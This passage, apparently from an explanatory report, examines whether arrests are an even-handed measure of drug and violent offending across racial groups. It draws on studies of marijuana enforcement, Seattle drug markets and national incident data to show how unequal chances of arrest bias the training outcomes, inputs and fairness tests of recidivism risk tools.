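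3. Dividing 3.6 by 1.22 gives 2.9, so there were almost three times as many arrests per Black user as per White user.

The estimate depends on whether arrests are compared with drug use in general or with dependence. In 2010, 2.4% of Black people over 25 were dependent on an illicit drug, compared with 1.1% of White people. If dependence is a better guide to the risk of arrest than drug use in general, the Black-to-White ratio in the chance of arrest falls from 2.9 to about 1.6. Heavier use could then explain a good part of the gap among older adults, but not among people aged 18 to 25, because Black people in that age group were slightly less likely than White people to be dependent (5.2% against 5.6%).

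Under-reporting of drug use could explain the whole gap only if Black users hid their use far more often than White users did. For arrests per user to have been equal in 2009, about 32% of Black people would have had to be users, but only 10.9% said they were. Two-thirds of Black users would have had to hide their drug use, assuming every White user told the truth. If some White users hid theirs too, that share would have to be higher.

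Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) cite evidence in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* that both groups under-report drug use and that Black respondents may do so more. They judge the likely difference too small to explain the disparities in their data. Household surveys also tend to miss people who are homeless or in institutions. Beckett points out that this lowers estimates of drug use most for groups with more people in those situations, so it too could exaggerate the gap.

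### Marijuana possession

Most arrests for drug use are for possession. An officer rarely sees someone take a drug but may find it in a pocket or a car, usually by searching. Butcher and colleagues studied marijuana enforcement using police records from 2,083 counties for 2017 to 2019. They counted incidents in which the only offences were using, possessing or buying marijuana.

For each county, the study used the national survey to estimate how many days a year Black and White residents used marijuana, based on their age, sex and poverty status. Dividing recorded incidents by days of use gives an enforcement rate for each group. The *enforcement ratio* is the Black rate divided by the White rate, so a ratio of 2 means police recorded twice as many incidents per day of use among Black residents as among White residents. Because the calculation uses days of use, not the number of users, more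 frequent use by one group cannot produce a high ratio.

Butcher and colleagues then repeated the calculation using days on which people bought marijuana in public. The table shows how many counties fell in each range. A county with a ratio above 5 is also counted in the ranges above 2 and above 1.25.

| Offending measured by | Ratio below 0.8 | Above 1.25 | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
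| Days of use | 38 | 1,660 | 1,494 | 734 |
| Days of buying in public | 372 | 994 | 574 | 173 |

The ratio measured by days of use is above 2 in 72% of counties. Many counties are small, so their ratios are imprecise, but in 1,118 counties even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 2.

Public buying seems to explain a large part of this disparity. Among male users aged 18 to 25 who lived above the poverty line, Black men bought marijuana on about 10 days a month, compared with 7 for White men. In their most recent purchase, 35% of the Black men and 20% of the White men bought in public, and 30% of the Black men and 16% of the White men bought from a stranger. When Butcher and colleagues measured offending by the number of days people bought in public, the share of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 28%. By this measure, enforcement was noticeably heavier for White residents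 in 18% of counties.

That second measure probably overstates how much of the gap public buying explains. It treats private buying and use as carrying no risk of arrest, yet about one in six incidents involving young men in metropolitan areas took place in a home. Measured by days of use, the enforcement ratio was about 2.5 for incidents in homes and 3.5 for incidents in the street, so a gap remains even indoors. Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi concluded in a 2006 analysis, described by Mitchell and Caudy, that riskier buying accounted for only a small part of the difference in arrests.

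The gap arises mostly from how often police find the marijuana, before an officer decides whether to make an arrest. In metropolitan areas, police made an arrest in 79% of marijuana incidents involving young Black men and 77% of those involving young White men. Counting only incidents that ended in arrest also made little difference to the enforcement ratios. The records do not show what led to each search, so it is unclear how many discoveries began with a traffic stop or an investigation into something else.

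Butcher and colleagues found similar gaps for offences unrelated to buying marijuana. The enforcement ratio was above 2 for drunk driving in 73% of the counties with data, and for drunkenness in 62%. Counties with high ratios for these offences also tended to have high ratios for marijuana. Police may watch Black residents more closely in those counties, or Black residents may commit several kinds of offence where police are more likely to see them, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

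The ratios are probably too low because the police records count many Hispanic people as White. If police enforce marijuana laws more heavily against Hispanic people than against other White people, counting the two groups together raises the White enforcement rate and hides part of the difference.

### Selling drugs in Seattle

The racial gap in arrests is wider for selling drugs than for possessing them. *Blacks Less Likely To Sell Drugs, Much More Likely To Be Arrested* (McCormack, 2014) reports a Brookings Institution analysis in which Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as White Americans to be arrested for selling drugs and 2.5 times as likely for possession. These ratios compare whole populations and do not adjust for how many people in each group sell or use drugs.

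*Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) compared the people arrested for delivering drugs in Seattle with the people supplying them. Black people made up about 8% of the city's population but 64% of those arrested for drug delivery between January 1999 and April 2001. Under Washington law, delivery means knowingly passing a drug to someone else, so it includes sharing as well as selling. To find out who was supplying drugs, the researchers surveyed clients of the city's needle exchanges and watched two open-air drug markets. Beckett's 2004 report, commissioned by public defenders for a case involving defendants charged with delivering heroin or cocaine, gives fuller figures from the same sources.

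In the survey, 553 clients described who supplied them in 909 deliveries. The table compares their answers with arrests from planned drug operations. The remaining suppliers and arrested people were mostly Latino.

| Drug | Deliveries compared | Black / White suppliers | Arrests | Black / White people arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 464 | 7.5% / 55% | 356 | 16% / 45% |
| Methamphetamine | 81 | 7% / 81% | 11 | 9% / 64% |
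| Crack cocaine | 32 | 47% / 41% | 1,594 | 79% / 9% |

For heroin, the Black share of arrests was 2.1 times the Black share of deliveries, while the White share of arrests was 0.82 times the White share of deliveries. Dividing 2.1 by 0.82 shows that a heroin delivery by a Black supplier was about 2.6 times as likely to lead to arrest as one by a White supplier. Beckett gives 2.8, which is the result if the percentages are rounded first. The same calculation for crack gives a ratio of almost 8, but it is based on the answers of only 32 people.

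Differences in how often people sold drugs cannot explain these ratios, because the survey counts deliveries rather than sellers. Only about 47% of needle exchange clients took part, and Black clients were less likely to do so than White clients, but correcting for this raised the Black share of deliveries by only about 0.2 percentage points.

#### The type of drug

Crack accounted for about a third of Seattle's outdoor drug transactions but three-quarters of the planned arrests. A crack sale was more than four times as likely to lead to arrest as a heroin sale.

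In Beckett's figures, Black people made up about 65% of those arrested for supplying heroin, crack, powder cocaine or methamphetamine. The figures suggest that if police had divided their arrests among these drugs in proportion to outdoor sales, but the racial mix of arrests for each drug had stayed the same, the Black share would have been about 36%. If the racial mix for each drug had also matched the survey, it would have been about 26%.

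On this calculation, the focus on crack explains roughly three-quarters of the difference between 65% and 26%. But the result depends on the order of the steps. Correcting the racial mix first lowers the Black share to 39%, and the focus on crack then explains only about a third of the difference. Both estimates depend on those 32 crack buyers.

#### Where police looked

The two open-air markets were downtown, where buyers and sellers were racially mixed, and in Capitol Hill, where most were White. Observers saw 11.5 deliveries an hour downtown and 2.6 an hour in Capitol Hill, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. Over the 28 months of arrest data, police made 548 planned arrests for supplying serious drugs downtown and 18 in Capitol Hill, a ratio of 30 to 1. An observed delivery was therefore about seven times as likely to lead to arrest downtown as in Capitol Hill.

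Within the downtown market, the racial gap was much smaller. Observers saw slightly more White suppliers than Black ones, but 52% of the people arrested there for supplying any illegal drug were Black and 38% were White. Black suppliers were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be arrested as White suppliers, or slightly more. Much of the citywide gap thus came from which markets police chose to target.

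The police preference for outdoor markets mattered less. Nine in ten planned arrests took place outdoors, where 66% of the people arrested were Black, but 49% of those arrested indoors were Black too. Those indoor arrests also involved crack far more often than indoor sales did.

To test whether police concentrated on downtown because of other crime there, Beckett compared drug arrests with reported violent and property crimes in each census tract, a small area used for official statistics. Crime explained 49% of the variation in drug arrests between tracts. But 64% of the drug arrests came from four tracts where police made far more of them than crime predicted. One of these tracts had about 3,000 reported crimes, which predicted roughly 100 drug arrests, but police made about 300.

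Complaints from the public did not match the pattern of arrests either. About 63% concerned suspected drug activity in homes, and only 10% concerned open-air markets.

Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012), in *Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement*, used drug-related calls to the police and reported crimes, and reached a different conclusion about Seattle. According to a summary on the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's page *Michael Smith*, Black people were less likely than White people to be arrested, by a factor of about 1.5 across the city. This is useful evidence on whether police were responding to the public, but weaker evidence on whether Black and White sellers faced the same chance of arrest, because callers can report only the dealing they notice and may be readier to report some sellers than others. Even if police went where the calls and crimes were, sellers in those places would have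 been more likely to be caught than sellers elsewhere.

The disparity in Seattle persisted after the original study. Beckett's later report, also called *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, found that 67% of people arrested for delivering serious drugs in 2005 and 2006 were Black. A 2025 opinion column in the South Seattle Emerald, *Everything Is Political Seattle's Recent Drug Law Fails Black Folks*, quotes a report that Black people in Seattle are 4.1 times as likely as White people to be charged with possession. That figure isn't adjusted for differences in drug use, and it reflects prosecutors' decisions as well as police work. *Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race* (Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues, 2005) did compare possession arrests in the city with drug use. It found that Black people made up a larger share of those arrested for marijuana, methamphetamine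 and crack than of those who used these drugs.

### Following the same people over time

The Seattle and marijuana studies compare totals for whole groups. Mitchell and Caudy instead used a survey in which the same young people reported both their offending and their arrests. It began in 1997 with 8,984 Americans aged 12 to 16, who were interviewed repeatedly until 2009. Respondents typed their answers about crime into a computer so that the interviewer would not see what they wrote.

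| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reported any drug offence | 57.0% | 63.4% |
| Used marijuana | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| Used hard drugs | 11.4% | 27.3% |
| Sold drugs | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Had a drug arrest | 10.4% | 6.8% |

Dividing the last row by the first gives a direct estimate of the chance that someone who commits drug offences is arrested for one at least once. The chance is 18% for Black respondents and 11% for White respondents, a ratio of 1.7. Both percentages may be too low, because after 2003 the survey put its questions about crime and arrests only to respondents who had already had contact with the justice system and to a 10% sample of the others.

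Under-reporting is again unlikely to explain the whole gap. Black offenders would have had the same 11% chance of arrest only if 97% of Black respondents had committed a drug offence.

Fewer Black respondents sold drugs, but the average number of sales was similar in the two groups (24 for Black respondents and 21 for White). This suggests that the Black respondents who sold drugs did so more often, which would give them more chances to be caught. Mitchell and Caudy therefore built a statistical model that accounted for how often people offended.

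The model estimates how each person's odds of a drug arrest changed with age. Without adjustments, Black respondents' odds were about 83% higher than White respondents' by their early twenties and 235% higher by their late twenties. Mitchell and Caudy then adjusted for earlier drug use, drug sales and the income from them, gun carrying, assaults, property crime and previous arrests for other offences. This reduced the difference by only about 15%. Living in an inner-city neighbourhood with gangs raised the odds of a drug arrest by 78%, but adjusting for it hardly changed the racial gap.

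Mitchell and Caudy conclude that differences in offending and neighbourhood leave about 85% of the racial gap in drug arrests unexplained. They say this is consistent with racial bias by police but does not prove it.

The 85% covers only how the racial gap in drug arrests grows with age, not how large it was to begin with, because the model removes every fixed difference between people, including race itself. The model also uses only people who had at least one drug arrest. Removing fixed differences weakens the test of neighbourhoods too, because the estimate of a gang neighbourhood's effect comes only from people whose circumstances changed, not from those who lived in one throughout the study.

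Mitchell and Caudy also had no direct measure of whether people bought, used or sold drugs in public. Public buying made a large difference in the county data on marijuana, so it could account for some of what their model leaves unexplained.

### What the drug gap means for rearrest

Most risk assessment tools count an arrest for almost any offence, which narrows the gap seen in drug arrests. Suppose reoffenders in two groups have an 18% and an 11% chance of a drug arrest, as in Mitchell and Caudy's survey, and both groups also commit other crimes that carry a separate 50% chance of arrest. Their overall chances of arrest are then 59% and 55%. For reoffenders who commit only drug offences, the chances stay at 18% and 11%. The label bias in a tool's data therefore depends on how many reoffenders commit only drug offences and on how unevenly police enforce drug laws.

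The racial gap may also be larger or smaller among the people whom courts and prisons assess. The marijuana study and Mitchell and Caudy's survey cover the general population, most of whom have no criminal record. Police may already know people on bail or parole, and parole officers may test parolees for drugs. Closer supervision could narrow the gap by making detection likely for everyone, or widen it if officers supervise one group more strictly.

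*Race, Prediction, and Discretion* (Baradaran, 2013) compared arrests for drug and violent crimes in the United States and concluded that police arrested Black people disproportionately for drug crimes but showed no racial bias in other arrests. Butcher and colleagues' results for drunk driving and drunkenness do not fit easily with such a sharp division between drug crimes and all others. Police usually discover those offences themselves too, so the more important distinction may be between offences that officers have to find and offences that victims report.

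## Is arrest an even-handed measure of violent crime?

Many researchers expect the label bias found in drug arrests to shrink or disappear when a fairness test counts only arrests for violent crime. Victims report much of this crime, so whether police learn of it depends less on where they patrol. Officers also have less discretion to let a suspect go for a serious assault than for possessing a little marijuana.

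Nationally, the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders. But the chance of arrest varies greatly between police agencies and violent offences. In a study of about 3.5 million recorded incidents, Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than White offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drug offences.

### The case for violent arrest

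Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what services to offer them. They matched 33,074 Black and White people under supervision by age, sex and type of offence, and followed them for at least a year. In that time 31% of the Black group and 24% of the White group had a new arrest of any kind. For violent offences, the figures were 9% and 6%.

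Skeem and Lowenkamp based their main conclusions on violent arrest, which they called "the most unbiased criterion available". They reasoned that police bias affects arrests less where officers have less discretion, as with violent crime. They also cited surveys in which victims' descriptions of offenders match arrest records. In the figures they quote, about 60% of robbery victims said the robber was Black. Surveys of people's own offending show racial differences similar to those in arrest records, particularly for serious violence.

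Their last argument was that when someone's risk factors on the PCRA change, their chance of rearrest changes too. This suggests that arrests follow behaviour to some extent. But it is weak evidence that arrests are even-handed across races, because rearrest would still track changes in risk factors if police caught half of the violent reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other.

The argument from discretion is also incomplete, because officers exercise discretion only over suspects they have identified, and in many robberies nobody can say who the robber was. Even if officers treated every known suspect alike, witnesses' willingness to name someone and the time detectives spend on a case could differ between groups.

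The PCRA did well on this test. Its AUC for violent arrest was 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for White people. At the same score, White people were slightly less likely to have a new violent arrest, so the tool modestly overestimated their risk. A later study of 67,784 people under federal supervision, *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, also used violent arrest as its outcome. Whether such results apply to reoffending depends on whether Black and White violent offenders are equally likely to be arrested.

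### Victims' descriptions compared with arrests

The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of households about crimes against them, including those they never reported to police. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck 2021), a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, compares victims' descriptions of offenders from this survey with FBI arrest figures. "Serious" crimes in the table are rape or sexual assault, robbery, and aggravated assault, which usually involves a weapon or serious injury. The wider category adds simple assault. Neither category includes murder.

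| | Share of all offenders | Share of offenders in crimes reported to police | Share of people arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All non-fatal violent crime** | | | |
| White | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| **Serious non-fatal violent crime** | | | |
| White | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.5% | 12.0% | 21.4% |

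Dividing a group's share of arrests by its share of offenders shows how its chance of arrest compares with the average. For all violent crime reported to police, this ratio is 0.95 for both Black and White offenders, so their chances of arrest were about equal. For serious reported crime, it is 0.84 for Black offenders and 0.95 for White offenders, so Black offenders were about 11% less likely to be arrested than White offenders. Beck found no statistically significant racial difference between offenders and arrests for serious crime, but the estimates are so imprecise that a real gap of that size is quite possible.

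Black people made up 29% of all violent offenders when unreported crimes are included, but 35% of offenders in reported crimes, so victims or witnesses were more likely to call the police when the offender was Black. Across all violent crimes, reported or not, a Black offender was about 1.3 times as likely as a White offender to be arrested. For serious crimes the ratio was 1.14. These ratios are more relevant to testing a risk assessment tool than ratios for reported crimes alone, because reoffending goes undetected both when nobody calls the police and when detectives fail to find the offender.

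Arrest figures and survey figures differ most for Hispanic people, who made up 21% of those arrested for serious violence but 12% of the offenders in reported crimes. Some of that difference may be survey error, since victims can't always tell whether an offender is Hispanic. In 2018 they couldn't tell in 9% of incidents with a single offender and 12% of those with several.

A newer survey has not settled the question. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, report that victims described White offenders in 47% of violent incidents, Black offenders in 28% and Hispanic offenders in 16%. They do not compare these figures with arrests. They also count incidents, whereas Beck counted each offender, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

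The 2024 figures are also less precise, because the Bureau gave half of its sample a redesigned questionnaire and based the report on the other half. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that only about 49% of the people selected for the survey answered it. The published confidence intervals do not account for any differences in experience between those who answered and those who did not.

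Label bias could exist even if the national figures matched perfectly. Police could be more likely to arrest Black offenders in some cities and White offenders in others, and the two differences could cancel out in the national totals. Detecting this requires records of individual crimes.

### Arrest rates in 3.5 million incidents

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses data from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies send the FBI details of each crime they record. The study covers 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that were reporting all their crime data through the system by 2014. It includes only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. The arrest rate is the share of these incidents in which police made an arrest.

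| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 0.53 |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 0.71 |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 0.92 |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 0.93 |

For all five offences, police made arrests less often when the offender was Black, though the gap was small for murder and rape. For assault, the gap comes from crimes in which the offender and victim were of the same race. An aggravated assault led to arrest in 62% of cases when both were White and 43% when both were Black. When one was Black and the other White, the rate was 51% regardless of which was the offender. Robbery is the exception, with arrest rates of 30% for White people who robbed Black victims and 21% for Black people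 who robbed White victims.

The arrest rate for rape was 27% for both Black and White offenders when the victim was of the offender's own race. Police made arrests less often when the victim was of a different race, which was true of 37% of recorded rapes by Black offenders and 3% of those by White offenders. This difference accounts for the small overall gap in arrest rates.

These results seem to conflict with Beck's, in which Black and White offenders had about the same chance of arrest once a crime was reported. Part of the reason may be that Fogliato and colleagues left out all incidents with more than one offender, which involved 47% of Black offenders and 23% of White offenders in Beck's data. The 16 states are also not representative of the country. Tennessee and Michigan supplied about two-fifths of the simple assaults, and each has a large, mostly Black city with a very low arrest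 rate.

Recording practices could also distort arrest rates. An agency that leaves out incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime. Arrest rates for simple assault ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont, and nobody can tell from the data how much of that range is due to differences in police work rather than in recording.

The records also count almost all Hispanic people as White. If Hispanic offenders are more likely to be arrested than other White offenders, as Beck's figures suggest, including them raises the White arrest rate and makes the gap look wider. Counting Hispanic people as White had the opposite effect in the marijuana data, where it hid part of the disparity.

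The most important omission is unreported crime. Beck's figures imply that serious violent crimes with Black offenders were about 1.28 times as likely to be reported to the police as those with White offenders. If that held for each offence in the 16 states, the Black-to-White ratio in the chance of arrest would rise from 0.71 to about 0.9 for aggravated assault, and from 0.53 to about 0.67 for robbery. This rough calculation combines different places and years, but it suggests that differences in reporting could offset most of the gap for aggravated assault while leaving a substantial gap for robbery.

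### Memphis, Nashville and Detroit

Much of the gap arises because Black and White offenders live in different police jurisdictions. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but combining the two cities produces a gap of 15 percentage points.

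As a simplified example, suppose each city records 1,000 assaults, and police in each city make arrests at the same rate for both groups.

| | Black offenders | Arrests | White offenders | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis (26% arrested) | 890 | 231 | 110 | 29 |
| Nashville (54% arrested) | 570 | 308 | 430 | 232 |
| Both cities | 1,460 | 539 (37%) | 540 | 261 (48%) |

The combined figures show a gap of 11 points, although neither city treats the groups differently. Black offenders have the lower overall rate because more of them are in Memphis. Statisticians call this distortion Simpson's paradox. Small differences within the cities account for the remaining few points of the real gap.

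Memphis strongly affects the statewide figures for Tennessee, where the gap was 20 points. The city accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by White offenders.

Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan. It accounted for 36% of simple assaults by Black offenders and 2% of those by White offenders. Police made arrests in 20% of cases there, compared with 43% in the rest of the state. If race made no difference to the chance of arrest inside or outside the city, Detroit alone would still produce a gap of about 8 percentage points, just over half of Michigan's actual 14.

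South Carolina fits this pattern less well, because the racial gap there was about as large in the main cities as in the surrounding areas. Even so, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates, as in most of the other states.

Comparing offenders within the same state removes much of the gap in arrest rates for aggravated assault but less of it for robbery. Averaged across the states, the gap was 6 percentage points for aggravated assault, down from 18 in the pooled data, and 11 points for robbery, down from 17. Some gap also remained within individual agencies, usually with higher arrest rates for White offenders.

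The source of the gap affects what a fairness test will find. A test confined to Memphis might show little racial difference in the chance of arrest for assault, while a test of the same tool across Tennessee would show a large one. A statewide tool trained on rearrests without accounting for where people live would also tend to underestimate how often people in Memphis reoffend, whether they were Black or White.

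### An unstable race coefficient

Arrest also depends on the circumstances of the crime, so Fogliato and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each type of offence. This statistical model estimates how the odds of arrest change with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The models included the age, sex and race of the offender and victim, their relationship, any weapon or injury, the time and place, the state, and details of the police agency.

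With these adjustments, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders than for Black offenders in robberies, and only 3% to 4% higher in assaults. For rape and murder, the difference was not statistically significant. Other characteristics mattered much more. The odds of arrest for robbery fell by more than half if the robber was a stranger. For simple assault, the odds were about 27% lower in an agency where 89% of offenders are Black, as in Memphis, than in one where 57% are, as in Nashville.

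The model assumes that being White multiplies the odds of arrest by the same factor in every kind of incident, and its race coefficients can be read as the effect of an offender's race on arrest only if that assumption holds. To check it, the researchers grouped incidents by one characteristic at a time, such as the victim's race or the offender's age, and refitted the model to repeated random samples from each group. If the assumption had been correct, the race coefficient would have stayed roughly the same.

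The difference in the odds of arrest between Black and White offenders varied considerably, and in some groups it reversed. White offenders generally had higher odds of arrest than Black offenders when the victim was White. When the victim was Black, the difference was weaker, and for rape and simple assault White offenders had lower odds. Black offenders' lower odds of arrest for assault were clearest in agencies with a mix of Black and White offenders. The difference was weak or reversed where nearly all offenders were of one race.

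A single coefficient for race averages these different relationships, so it depends on which incidents are in the sample. A study with more White victims could find that police arrest White offenders more readily, and a study with more Black victims could find the reverse, even if police behaved the same way in both. This is a problem for earlier research that used similar models and reported one figure for race.

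A 2019 study by Lantz and Wenger, described by Fogliato and colleagues, examined violent incidents from 2003 to 2012. Overall, arrest was less likely when the offender was Black. But when Black and White people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested than their White co-offenders. This second comparison is valuable because both people committed the same crime against the same victim in the same place. Crimes by racially mixed groups may not be typical, but the result suggests that the lower overall arrest rates for Black offenders come from the circumstances of their crimes rather than from lenient treatment of Black suspects.

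### Less effort or less cooperation

One explanation for the low arrest rates in agencies with many Black offenders is that police put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims. Criminologists call this *benign neglect*. Since most violence is between people of the same race, neglect of Black victims would mostly benefit Black offenders. Such neglect would also be consistent with the small gaps for murder and rape, which police are less free to ignore than minor assaults.

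The staffing figures give this explanation little support. Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had slightly more officers per resident and about the same number per recorded incident. That rules out a simple shortage of officers as the cause, but these agencies could still have assigned officers to other work.

The other explanation is that victims and witnesses in Black communities cooperate less with the police. Some may fear retaliation, and others may distrust officers because of past misconduct or frequent street stops. Without a witness, police often cannot identify the offender in a robbery or assault. Lower cooperation could still be consistent with the evidence that people are more likely to report violence when the victim is Black, because someone may call for help during an attack and then refuse to give a statement.

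The incident records contain only one direct measure of cooperation. Police can close a case without an arrest if the victim refuses to cooperate, and the share of cases closed for this reason was the same for Black and White offenders and victims. However, police can close a case this way only after they have identified the offender and gathered enough evidence for an arrest. The measure therefore misses the most important kind of non-cooperation, when witnesses never name the offender.

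The two explanations can both be true, and one may contribute to the other if people stop helping detectives who rarely solve cases. Local law may also matter. Some places require officers to make an arrest when someone reports violence by a partner, which would raise arrest rates for assault there. Whatever the cause, arrest records miss a larger share of violent reoffenders in areas with low arrest rates.

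### What the robbery rates would imply for a risk score

Suppose a tool gives a Black person and a White person the same 5% chance of rearrest for robbery, and the pooled arrest rates apply to both. Dividing by those rates gives the chance that each commits a robbery:

- White person: 5% / 0.36 = about 14%
- Black person: 5% / 0.19 = about 26%

A Black person would therefore have a higher risk of reoffending than a White person with the same score. For drug offences, the error is reversed. In Mitchell and Caudy's survey, the chance of arrest for drug offenders was 18% for Black respondents and 11% for White respondents. At those rates, a 5% risk of a drug arrest corresponds to a 28% chance of offending for a Black person and 45% for a White person. A tool that predicts arrest for any offence combines the two errors, which may partly cancel out.

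The robbery calculation is only an illustration and should not be used to correct real scores, because it assumes that a person who reoffends commits exactly one robbery and that the police know about it. If each robber committed five, with an independent chance of arrest each time, 89% of the White robbers and 65% of the Black robbers would be arrested at least once. A 5% risk of rearrest would then mean a 6% risk of reoffence for a White person and 8% for a Black person, a much smaller difference than with one robbery each. Unreported robberies would raise both risks of reoffence.

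Applying a single arrest rate to each race would also be wrong wherever the gap comes from differences between cities. In the simple assault figures, a 5% risk of rearrest corresponds to about a 19% risk of reoffence in Memphis and 9% in Nashville, and race makes little difference within either city. Adjusting scores by race would make them less accurate, because it would raise the estimate for a Black person in Nashville, where the arrest rate is high, and lower it for a White person in Memphis, where the arrest rate is low.

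Skeem and Lowenkamp found that Black people had slightly more violent arrests than White people with the same PCRA score. If Black violent offenders are less likely to be arrested than White ones, as in the incident data, the gap in reoffending is larger than the gap in arrests, and the tool understates Black people's risk by more than it appears to. If they are more likely to be arrested, as Beck's figures for all crimes suggest, the gap in reoffending is smaller and could even reverse. Arrests for violent crime are probably less distorted than drug arrests, but they don't show which of these is true.

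### Offences that seldom lead to arrest

Police *clear* a crime when they make an arrest for it or close it by "exceptional means", for example because the offender has died or a prosecutor declines to take the case. They cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Asher's *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (2026) puts the clearance rate for murder at 66.5%, up from about 50% in 2021 and 2022.

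Robbery and rape are much less likely than murder or aggravated assault to end in arrest. Fogliato and colleagues counted every incident recorded in the 16 states they studied, including those with several offenders or none identified, and found that police had made arrests in 58% of murders, 50% of aggravated assaults, 24% of robberies, and 24% of rapes.

Clearance rates overstate the chance of arrest, especially for rape. Police closed about 20% of the rape cases by exceptional means, mostly because prosecutors declined to proceed or victims did not cooperate. In such a case, police know who the offender is and have enough evidence to arrest him, but a recidivism study that relies on arrests still counts him as a non-reoffender.

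Many rapes never reach the police. Tapp and Coen estimate that victims or others reported 24% of rapes and sexual assaults in 2024, compared with 69% of aggravated assaults. The estimate for rape was 46% a year earlier, and the small number of rape victims in the survey probably explains part of the drop. Multiplying each year's estimate by the 24% arrest rate for reported rapes suggests that between 6% and 11% of rapes lead to an arrest. For aggravated assault, the same calculation gives 29% to 35%.

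A tool that predicts arrest for any violent crime would therefore underestimate the risk posed by people whose likely offence is rape. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of committing one violent offence in the next few years, which would be an aggravated assault for one and a rape for the other. The first has about a 6% or 7% chance of a recorded rearrest, but the second has only a 1% or 2% chance, so a well-calibrated tool would put the potential rapist in a much lower risk category. This error affects Black and White offenders almost equally, so a comparison between racial groups could miss it.

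## What if the arrest record is also an input to the score?

Most risk assessment tools count a person's past arrests or convictions, so unequal chances of arrest distort the score as well as the outcome that researchers test it against. Suppose two people each have two prior arrests. The first lives where police make one arrest for every two offences, and the second lives where they make one for every four. The first has committed about four offences and the second about eight, but a tool that counts arrests gives them the same score.

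A test based on rearrest would miss this difference. If both people keep offending at their previous rates, the first will commit four more offences over the next period of the same length, and the second will commit eight. Each can expect two more arrests, so the tool would appear right to treat them alike.

Two people who behave alike get different scores if their chances of arrest differ. If both had committed eight offences, and the first had a 50% chance of arrest for each offence and the second a 25% chance, the first would have about four prior arrests and the second about two, so the tool would rate the first as the greater risk.

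### Predicting where police make arrests

In an extreme case, a tool can seem to predict reoffending when it only picks out people who live where police make more arrests. Suppose two neighbourhoods each contain 1,000 people, and 40% of the people in each will reoffend. The tool gives a high rating to anyone with a prior arrest, which means 800 people in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 200 in the other. Within each neighbourhood, people with and without a prior arrest are equally likely to reoffend. Police rearrest half of the reoffenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a quarter in the other.

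| | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 400 | 400 |
| Rearrests, heavily policed neighbourhood | 160 | 40 |
| Rearrests, lightly policed neighbourhood | 20 | 80 |
| Rearrest rate | 18% | 12% |

In this example, people with a high rating are no more likely to reoffend than people with a low one, but they are one and a half times as likely to have a new arrest, because police catch 45% of the reoffenders with high ratings and 30% of those with low ones. Most of the earlier formulas assume that the chance of arrest among a group's reoffenders is unrelated to the score, and that assumption fails here. The chance of arrest can differ in this way within a single racial group if its members live in neighbourhoods that police patrol differently.

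### Subgroup validity

A *feature* is information a model uses, such as age or the number of prior arrests. It has *subgroup validity* if it predicts the outcome equally well in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example of how errors in the record can undermine subgroup validity. Suppose a Black defendant and a White defendant have made the same number of drug sales and pose the same risk. The Black defendant probably has more drug arrests, so a tool that counts those arrests would wrongly rate that defendant as higher risk.

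A feature can also lack subgroup validity even when the records are perfect. When a man and a woman have much the same record, the woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence, so some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men.

If the outcome is accurately recorded, developers can solve the statistical problem simply by adding group membership to the model or fitting a separate model for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a model of violent reoffending might then give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. But such a model has to use race explicitly, and American courts are suspicious of government decisions based on race.

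The solution can fail if the outcome is also an arrest. For the two people with two prior arrests, each past arrest corresponds to one future arrest in both neighbourhoods, so separate models for the two neighbourhoods, trained on rearrest, would give past arrests the same weight. But each past arrest corresponds to two future offences in the heavily policed neighbourhood and four in the other. Past arrests therefore have subgroup validity for rearrest but not for reoffence, and a researcher with only arrest data could not detect the problem.

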